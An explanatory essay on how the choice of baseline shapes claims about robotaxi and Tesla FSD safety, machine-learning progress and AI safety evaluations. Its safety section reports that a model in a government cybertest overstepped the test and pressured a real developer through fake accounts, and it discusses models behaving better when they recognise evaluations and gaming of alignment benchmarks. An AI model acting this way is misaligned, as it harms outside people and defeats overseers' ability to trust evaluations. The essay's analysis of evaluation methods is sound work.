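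Nobody has been able to adjust properly for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and in the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the baseline understates how often people would crash in the same conditions. Speed limits may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, so its cars may do more of their driving where crashes tend to be mild.

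### Newer cars

Waymo's cars are recent models, while the human baseline includes old ones without automatic braking. Insurance data allow a comparison with people in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The study used two baselines, one of all drivers and one of drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

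| Type of claim | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against drivers of recent cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% | 2 points |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

All four reductions were statistically significant. Drivers of recent cars were a considerably stronger baseline than all drivers, even though using them changed the reductions only slightly. Waymo had 8% as many injury claims as all drivers and 10% as many as drivers of recent cars, so drivers of recent cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than all drivers (1 − 8/10). For property damage, the same calculation gives about 14%. Both figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

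In general, if a stronger baseline has k times the crash rate of a weaker one, then

new reduction = 1 − (1 − old reduction) ÷ k

With k = 0.8, a 92% reduction becomes 90%, but a 20% reduction disappears. Waymo's reduction is so large that the change of baseline barely affects it, but the same change could eliminate the apparent benefit of a driver-assistance feature with a modest effect.

### Severity and fault

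A driverless taxi often has nobody inside to get hurt. The car was empty in 48% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang looked at driverless cars from several companies and found that, among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. By Jang's estimate, empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes, although trips with and without passengers may also differ in route and speed.

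This weakens claims about injuries per crash more than it weakens the claim that Waymo has fewer crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down 82%.

Towing is a poor measure of severity for robotaxis because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the self-driving car was usually the one hit, often while stationary. Reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among self-driving cars as among human drivers when Jang treated any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, but none remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

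Waymo and the IIHS researchers count crashes regardless of fault. This is stricter than counting only those the car caused, because it includes crashes where the car brakes abruptly and another driver hits it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate only just includes no difference. Their cautious driving doesn't appear to have caused more rear-end crashes, but a claim based only on fault would have used the 91% figure.

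### Tesla's national average

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary, so its crash rate measures the software and the driver together. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives figures from earlier that year for manually driven Teslas.

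| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance as a multiple | Reduction in collisions per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 8.0 | 88% |
| Tesla without active safety, driven manually | 855,000 | 6.2 | 84% |
| Tesla with active safety, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.4 | 58% |

By Tesla's figures, people driving modern Teslas without FSD already go more than three times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. Most of the eightfold advantage over that average therefore does not come from FSD.

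Even the 58% depends partly on where people use the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of tables supporting its application for approval in Europe, shows that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety. Those manual drivers had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.00 on local streets. Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions than the manual drivers. Reweighting the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads lowers that reduction to 49%.

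Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that it does not show cause and effect. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that they are likely to choose easier miles. He also argues that owners who pay for FSD may differ from those who do not. If so, some of the 49% difference would remain even if the software had no effect on safety.

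The national average also counts a different kind of crash. Tesla says it took the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and compared it with the total miles driven nationwide. For its own cars, Tesla counts a "major collision" only if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Many cars are towed after a crash without their airbags deploying, so the human count includes milder crashes.

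Tesla had claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with driver assistance. When Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, to use airbag crashes for both sides of the comparison, the figure fell to about three times (Kirkham and Levy, *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech*, Reuters, 2026). Benedetti did not conclude that the system was three times safer, since the comparison had other flaws.

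Tesla also had no national figures that separated highways from other roads as its own data do, so it estimated them by applying the proportions in its manually driven fleet to the national total. It did the same for minor collisions. The "US average" for these categories is therefore partly based on Tesla data. Tesla argues that unreported crashes and other limitations could bias the average in either direction, and that manually driven Teslas are the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison. The second point is right, but that comparison shows the smallest advantage of the three.

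Newer results from Europe use this stronger baseline. EVWire (2026) reports that between April and July 2026, drivers using FSD in five countries had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles. People driving Teslas manually with active safety had 88 collisions in 266.8 million miles. At that rate, drivers using FSD would have had about nine. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the lower bound of the 95% interval is a 57% reduction. However, people may have used FSD on the easier journeys.

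Mismatched baselines have also made Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. That was about four times the human rate based on Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and about eight times the rate based on a government-based figure of one crash per 500,000 miles. The government-based figure appears to count crashes rather than the vehicles in them. As Waymo explains, this understates how often drivers crash, because a crash between two cars counts once but involves two drivers. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so the average driver has a crash about every 300,000 miles. On that basis, Tesla's robotaxis crashed about five times as often as human drivers. That comparison may still be too harsh, because many minor human crashes go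 unreported.

### Choosing the human standard

The average driver is the right baseline for a city estimating how replacing ordinary driving with robotaxis would affect its crash numbers. Current traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so removing some of their miles is a real benefit. But a robotaxi may replace a professional driver instead. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, and its then competitor Cruise had a much higher one. Waymo's sample was only about a million miles, and Waymo says public data still don't allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

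In Fortune (2026), David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative objects that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Per-mile rates can't show this, because a robotaxi also drives empty to reach its passengers. If half its miles were empty (an invented figure), it would drive two miles for each mile of a private car trip, and an 82% reduction per mile would become 64% per trip. The gap between the two reductions would be smaller in a comparison with human taxis, which also drive empty between fares.

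A sober, attentive driver is a better standard for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi instead. It also suits engineers judging whether software reacts well enough to release. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst as too easy and set out to model a "nominal safe driver". It now compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.

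No one can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. To match Waymo, they would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, or 68% fewer police-reportable crashes by the IIHS measure. That would be difficult, since careless drivers hit careful ones too. Waymo's cars probably crash less often than most careful drivers too, but by a smaller margin than the published percentages.

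The baseline for a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch on FSD should be the same car with automatic braking and the owner driving. A buyer choosing between brands would want a comparison with other new cars of a similar price. Even today's average driver is too weak a baseline for a government planning decades ahead, because the human crash rate should fall as older cars leave the road. A robotaxi's percentage advantage would then shrink even if it drove as well as before.

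## Earlier models and rival methods as the baseline for progress

In AI research, the baseline is usually another AI system, such as an earlier model, a rival method, or the same model before extra training. It may be out of date within months. Its score also depends on how much work goes into running it, which is often done by the team that hopes to beat it.

A comparison can exaggerate a new method's advantage even when every reported score is accurate. Most methods have adjustable settings, called hyperparameters, such as how much the model changes at each training step. A team may spend weeks tuning these settings for its own method and leave the rival's at their defaults. It may also test an old version of the rival, give the rival less computing time, or use a prompt format that doesn't suit it. Or the team may leave out a simple alternative that would have done nearly as well.

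### Too little tuning

Metric learning trains a program to place similar images close together and different images far apart, which helps with image search and face recognition. Many researchers reported that their new methods were more than twice as accurate as contrastive loss, a standard method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low scores for older methods to a 2016 paper. The 2016 paper's version of contrastive loss used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. For another old method, it set an important threshold at 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later researchers copied these scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

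Some papers also built their own method on a stronger network than their rivals had used. On a standard set of bird photographs, GoogleNet scores 41% before any metric learning, and ResNet50 scores 49%. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and claimed huge gains over rivals that had used GoogleNet.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods with the same network and the same automated search for good settings, then averaged ten training runs for each. The table shows how often each method placed an image nearest to another of the same kind.

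| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 to 2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% | −0.4 points |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% | 3.7 points |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% | 3.1 points |

Progress was small, but it wasn't zero. On cars, the best newer method made about a fifth fewer errors. (Picking the best of a dozen methods after seeing the results flatters it slightly.)

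Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's parameters during training, are a more recent case with more money at stake. The usual choice is AdamW, and researchers have claimed that newer optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned one setting, the learning rate, in an AdamW training recipe that several of these researchers had used. That alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

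With speeds, the baseline gap is a ratio instead of a difference:

speed-up over the weak baseline = speed-up over the strong baseline × strong baseline's speed relative to the weak one

A new optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW would be 2.2 times as fast as AdamW running at half its potential speed.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimisers separately. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on the largest models they trained, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up was only about 1.1 times. Giving every optimiser identical settings would have been unfair, because one setting, weight decay, works best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings could also change during training, so a team that stopped early might have picked the wrong winner.

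These speed-ups measure how much less training data an optimiser needs to reach the same result, not how much less time it takes. The fastest optimisers also do more calculation at each step, though good programming can keep the extra under 10%. An overhead close to 10% would cancel a speed-up of 1.1. Even so, a saving of a few percent would be worth having in a large training run, and the developers of the large model Kimi K2 have adopted a variant of Muon, one of the new optimisers. The speed-up was shrinking as models grew, and the tests stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, so they don't show how much Muon saves in a model as large as Kimi K2.

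Careful re-evaluations can also disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed an optimiser called Mars, while another team found the reverse in a benchmark from the same time. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the other team's smaller batches of data at each step, which suited its hardware. The strongest rival method may therefore depend on the computers a team has.

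### Unequal accuracy and slow rivals

Scientists describe the flow of fluids with partial differential equations, which computers solve approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster, sometimes claiming speed-ups of a thousand times or more.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, proposed that a fair comparison must test the methods at equal accuracy or running time and use a standard method that is efficient for the equation in question.

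Researchers often break the equal-accuracy rule by accident. They generate training data with a very accurate standard solver, train a less accurate network on it, and compare the two running times. But the standard solver would also run faster on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that a method could be orders of magnitude faster than itself by this kind of comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles, all available by April 2023, whose authors claimed to outperform a standard method on a fluid-related equation. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules. Just over half broke the rule on equal accuracy, and 25 used an inefficient standard method. Of the remaining 16 articles, two were doubtful and 14 seemed fair. When unsure, McGreivy and Hakim generally gave articles the benefit of the doubt. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

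McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. A claimed 80-fold speed-up became a slight slowdown, and a method reported as 24 times as fast was ten times slower. In the most cited article, a thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold, so the stronger baseline was about 140 times as fast as the original.

A sevenfold speed-up would still be valuable to someone who solves the same kind of equation many times, but it excludes the time spent generating data and training the network. Even a fair comparison of running times therefore overstates machine learning's advantage.

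The ten comparisons probably do not represent all 76 articles, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes. The 79% figure is better evidence of how common the problem was, though it depends on their judgement of which standard methods are efficient.

### Comparisons that nobody reports

Weak baselines make some new methods look better than standard ones when they are worse, and researchers may leave out many of the remaining unfavorable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim tested for such omissions with physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods for this kind of problem. They randomly sampled 60 articles on these networks and checked whether each compared the network's speed with a standard method's.

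Only seven did so anywhere, and only five in the abstract. Of the 76 articles claiming an advantage, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. In a wider random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning, 220 of the 232 abstracts that gave results mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that this does not prove reporting bias. Researchers may omit that these networks are slow, since their readers already know. But a newcomer who read only the published comparisons would get a far too favourable impression of machine learning.

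Selective publication can also make a baseline too strong. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) examined programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Small studies reported higher accuracy than large ones, although more data should not make a program less accurate. Scores from small studies vary more by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the high ones. They may also test repeatedly on the same few patients until a program fits those patients too closely.

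After correcting for both problems, Saidi and colleagues estimated that programs could identify schizophrenia from brain scans with about 73% accuracy (95% interval 70% to 81%). A later study of 1,100 people reached 80%, which is within that range. Their correction worked less well for autism. They estimated 87%, but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. A new program tested on a thousand patients could therefore look worse than an older rival whose published score came from fifty.

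### Starting models with scores that are too low

Reinforcement learning can make a language model better at mathematics by rewarding its correct answers to many problems. The natural baseline is the same model before this training. In 2025, two reanalyses found that many researchers had measured this baseline badly, although it should be easy to measure because they already have the model.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied how much the same model's score can vary. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems from a mathematics competition, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Because a model generates text partly at random, its scores varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls that randomness, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running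 a model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Models also lost points when the limit on answer length cut them off, or when the prompt lacked the format they were trained on.

Many teams started from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the unchanged model would differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven. A team that tested it once before training and once afterwards could report a large gain that was due only to chance.

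Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under one setup, with settings suited to each model. They averaged ten runs on each year's AIME problems and three runs on larger tests. The table gives some of the AIME averages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
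| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 problems, but its gain on the 2025 problems was not significant, possibly because its developers had tuned it to the older test. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably across tests. These were small models with publicly available training methods, so the results don't show how well reinforcement learning works in larger systems.

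Researchers can also choose among several starting points. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in a "base" version and an "instruct" version, which has had further training to follow instructions. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the base version of one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.3%. A version trained with a reinforcement-learning method called Oat-Zero scored 79.4%, and Alibaba's instruct version scored 82.9%. The Oat-Zero training gained 15 points over the base version, but the instruct version was still the better choice for this kind of problem. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero version scored higher, with 28.0% against 15.7% for the instruct version.

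Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers on reinforcement learning that had attracted wide attention online. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below the score from its developers or from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when measured properly.

One of the papers had reported that a Qwen model gained 29 points on the 500-problem test when training rewarded correct answers, 25 points when it rewarded wrong answers, and 21 points when rewards were random. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such training may mostly teach a model to present its answers in the format the test requires, which a better prompt can do without any training. This would explain why rewarding wrong answers also raised the score.

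Their comparison has its own weakness, because they set published scores side by side without running all the models again. Some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts that included a few worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a free change to the prompt. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two reanalyses are not fully independent.)

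*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that trained models and their baselines often get unequal computing budgets. It also argues that training can turn a model's "I don't know" into a confident guess, which may raise its score without adding knowledge.

A well-measured baseline is of little use if the test can no longer separate good methods from better ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) compared models trained on a benchmark's practice questions with models trained directly on its test questions, and found nearly the same scores. Training on the test questions should give about the highest score possible, so a better training method would have almost no room to score higher.

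### No simple alternative

Some papers leave out the strongest rival because it seems too simple to include, a problem that also affects research on safety and interpretability. An early example is research that tries to infer people's moods from their phones. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) noted that people differ a lot from one another in how stressed or happy they usually are, but that each person varies little from day to day. A program that always guesses a person's usual mood will therefore often be right, though it cannot detect a bad day.

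About 77% of the studies that DeMasi and colleagues reviewed did not compare their algorithms with a guess based on each person's usual mood. Many used a weaker baseline that assigns everybody the same mood. DeMasi and colleagues then trained standard algorithms on location data from two groups of volunteers. The algorithms easily beat the weaker baseline, but not the guess tailored to each person.

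| Prediction | Days wrong, guessing the usual mood | Days wrong, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stress (15 students) | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Happiness (second group) | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Stress (second group) | 25.2% | 23.4% |

The algorithm was never significantly better than simply guessing each person's usual mood. The guess had a small unfair advantage, because DeMasi and colleagues calculated the usual mood from every day of data, including the day in question. With at least 30 days per person, this can't have made much difference. The study also had few volunteers, and most were healthy. People with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make their usual mood a weaker guess and leave more for an algorithm to detect.

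Reviewers rarely have time to build a baseline that a paper is missing. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could build one instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies that had each presented a new deep-learning model in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. The tasks included predicting how well a chemical dissolves and how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

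For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote one program to make the predictions. The program had 30 minutes to run on an ordinary processor, with no internet access and no pretrained models. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and scored the results by

share of the gap recovered = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep-learning model's score − trivial score)

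where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. The median across tasks was 95.5%, and in 12 of the 36 the baseline matched or beat the published model. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had results below 50%. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

The 95.5% can make the baselines sound closer to the published models than they are, because it measures progress from a trivial rule, which is a very weak starting point. In predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial rule has an error of 11.2 and the deep-learning model 0.25. A baseline with an error of 0.80 would recover 95% of that gap, yet its error would be three times the model's. In predicting how well chemicals dissolve, the trivial rule has an error of 1.10 and the model 0.95, so a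 baseline that recovered 95% of the gap would be less than 1% worse than the model. Readers need the original scores as well as the percentage to judge what deep learning added.

Not all the baselines were simple. Ellington and colleagues had asked for a "reasonable" baseline and relied on the time limit and the ban on pretrained models to keep it modest. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, an established method that combines many small decision trees. The 12 ties and wins therefore show that a modest program, written and run with little effort, could predict about as well as the published model, but not that deep learning was unnecessary in those studies.

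Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores and did not rerun the deep-learning models. In 13 tasks, the published score was a single number for a study that had split its data in several ways, while the baseline used only one of those splits. So some of the 12 results, and some of the near misses, could change in a direct comparison.

Claude Opus 5 might also have seen the datasets or papers during training. A further experiment on nine tasks suggests it did not simply remember the answers. With the full paper and all the data, its baselines recovered a median of 88% of the gap. They recovered 82% without the paper, 17% without any training data, and nothing without the test inputs.

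The recovered share can't be used to tell whether the original researchers left out a good baseline, since some may already have reported one that did nearly as well as their model. All 36 studies also had public data, so they may have been done more carefully than most. The experiment is better evidence that checking now takes little time. A reviewer who gets a strong baseline within an hour can ask the researchers what their model adds, which may be something other than accuracy, such as insight into how a protein works.

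### Reading a release table

When a laboratory releases a language model, it usually publishes a table of test scores for the new model, its predecessor and some rivals.

| | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 80% | 70% |
| Reasoning effort | Highest | Medium |
| Tools | Web search, running code | None |
| Attempts | Best of 8 | 1 |
| Version | Current | Nine months old |

Only the first row would appear in a headline. The other rows, which are often in footnotes, could each account for part of the 10-point lead.

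A higher effort setting can multiply a model's score, as it did for one model in Google's exam of easy questions. Using the same setting for both models does not fully solve the problem, because "high" can mean different amounts of computing for different models. A better comparison, adapted from McGreivy and Hakim's rule of equal accuracy or equal running time, is between the models' scores at the same cost or their costs at the same score. If the rival would also reach 80% for the same money, the new model is no advance for someone paying by the task.

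Tools change what a test measures. A model that can run code may solve an arithmetic problem that it would get wrong unaided. Comparing a model with tools to a rival without them is fair if the rival can't use tools, but not if the laboratory left the rival's tools switched off.

A score based on 64 attempts per question may be their average, which is more precise than a score from one attempt but not higher. It may instead count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, which raises the score. A model with an independent 30% chance of solving a question on each attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, although real models gain less because they repeat their mistakes.

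Extra attempts can also change the gap between two models. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. With the same change, s1.1's lead over its own baseline grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. The score from several attempts is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works, while the score from one attempt is more useful to anyone else.

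A comparison with a rival model depends on the rival's version, including its date, its size and whether it is a base or an instruct model, and on where its score came from. If the laboratory making the comparison copied the score from elsewhere, the settings may not match. For example, across 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues listed, developers had capped answers at lengths ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the laboratory ran the rival itself, it may have used prompts developed for its own model.

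A quick check is to look up the score the rival's developer published for the same test, as Chandak and colleagues did for the Qwen models. If the invented rival's developer reported 76% instead of 70%, the new model's lead would be 4 points instead of 10. The developer has its own reasons to choose flattering settings, so without an independent test the lead could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 10 points.

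## Untreated models and simple methods as the baseline for safety claims

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives half as many dangerous answers. The baseline may be the same model without a particular safety method, such as extra training to refuse certain requests. The untreated model then works like a control group, and the difference shows what the method did. Or the baseline may be the developer's previous model. That comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but the two models differ in size, training data and much else, so it can't show that any safety method helped.

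Neither comparison shows whether the new model is safe enough. To judge that, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and compare the model's failure rate with that fixed level.

### Relative and absolute safety

In this invented example, two developers each halve the rate at which their model gives a dangerous answer.

| Model (invented data) | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Relative reduction | Failures left per million requests |
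|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 50% | 50,000 |
| B | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 100 |

The developers of Model A and Model B can both truthfully say they cut dangerous failures in half. But if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, Model A still fails at 50 times the limit, while Model B met the limit before the improvement. The right limit depends on the harm. A failure rate of 0.01% would be excellent for rude replies but alarming for usable instructions for making a weapon.

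An absolute rate of dangerous answers doesn't account for how much people use the model. If an improvement halves Model A's rate but its users then send ten times as many requests, the number of dangerous answers rises fivefold.

Low rates are also much harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 5%, a developer needs to test each version about 430 times. Detecting the fall from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000 tests of each version. A model that passes all of 1,000 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, which is 30 times Model B's final rate. Developers can run fewer tests if they choose requests likely to provoke a failure, but then the result no longer estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use.

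### Comparisons with an earlier model

A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how much an absolute rate depends on the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

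Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. The 21% is therefore the rate for something close to an untreated model on a task that calls for hacking. An ordinary user would presumably see such behaviour far less often.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Both organisations also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, so its successors look good when compared with it. With only 43 runs, some of that result may have been chance, in which case a successor would probably score better without being any safer.

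Test awareness is a more serious problem, because it can produce an apparent improvement of any size. Suppose a model oversteps in 20% of runs when it treats the task as real, but never when it recognises a test. Its measured rate is 20% if it never recognises tests, and falls to 5% for a successor that differs only in recognising three tests in four. The developer could report a 75% reduction even though the two models would behave identically outside testing.

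In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of evaluations might have weakened the evidence that the model was well behaved. A comparison between two models is more trustworthy if the developer also reports how often each one appeared to notice the test, although a model may notice without saying so.

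### Safety scores that rise with ability

A new model may also score higher on a safety test simply because it is more capable overall. A model that knows more, for instance, will usually do better on a test of whether it avoids false statements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) correlated dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores closely tracked ability and the amount of computing used in training. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as an advance in safety, which they called "safetywashing".

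Their argument amounts to a demand for a different baseline. Instead of the previous model, one would use the safety score to be expected of a model with the new one's ability:

safety gain beyond ability = new model's safety score − score expected at its level of ability

Suppose that, across past models, each extra point of general ability has come with 0.8 extra points on a safety test. A new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on ability and 9 points higher on safety. Given the past trend, we would expect 8 of those 9 safety points from the gain in ability alone, so safety work can explain only the remaining one.

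That subtraction can also remove gains that came from safety training. Developers tend to give their newer models both more general training and more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if safety training alone had raised the safety scores. Testing the same model with and without the safety method keeps its general training the same, so it can separate the two causes where a correlation can't. Models from the same developer also share data and methods, so several dozen models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

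An improvement in safety can still be valuable when it correlates strongly with general ability. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer dangerous medical answers, its users are safer whatever the cause. But it is an overstatement to credit safety research for the improvement, or to assume that the trend covers other dangers. Greater ability also makes a model more useful to criminals and better at evading supervision, and a test of false statements would not detect either problem.

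Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general ability in the data. A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a safety test good, though, because a test that measured only noise would also have one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Gaming could raise a safety score without raising ability, and researchers using the correlation method would then count it as a real advance.

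### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Because models may behave well only when tested, some researchers try to understand their internal workings instead, a field called interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, one of its best-known tools, have often performed worse than much simpler methods.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses them to detect one concept. Researchers label texts that do and do not contain the concept, then fit a weight to each activation so that

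score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is high when the concept is present. Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that is trained, without labels, to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of features and then reconstruct the activations from that list. Nearly all the features are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept the model uses. Another language model usually writes a description of each feature based on the texts that activate it.

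Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built from sparse autoencoder features with five baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. The autoencoder probes used the features that differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were a plain linear probe and four other standard methods that worked directly on the activations.

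The researchers tested whether someone who already had the five standard methods would gain by adding autoencoder probes. For each task, they selected the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, because picking the autoencoder with the best test score would have rewarded luck. When training data was plentiful, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average score. The probes also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

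Autoencoder probes also often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

A 2024 study had given autoencoder probes a slight advantage. It used each feature's highest value in the text, and its baseline did the same with raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value works poorly for raw activations. In their own tests on 60 tasks, autoencoder probes that used the whole text won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last word or word-piece. When they added a baseline that learned which parts of the text to weigh most heavily, the win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins depended on the weaker baseline, as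 happened with under-tuned baselines in other AI research.

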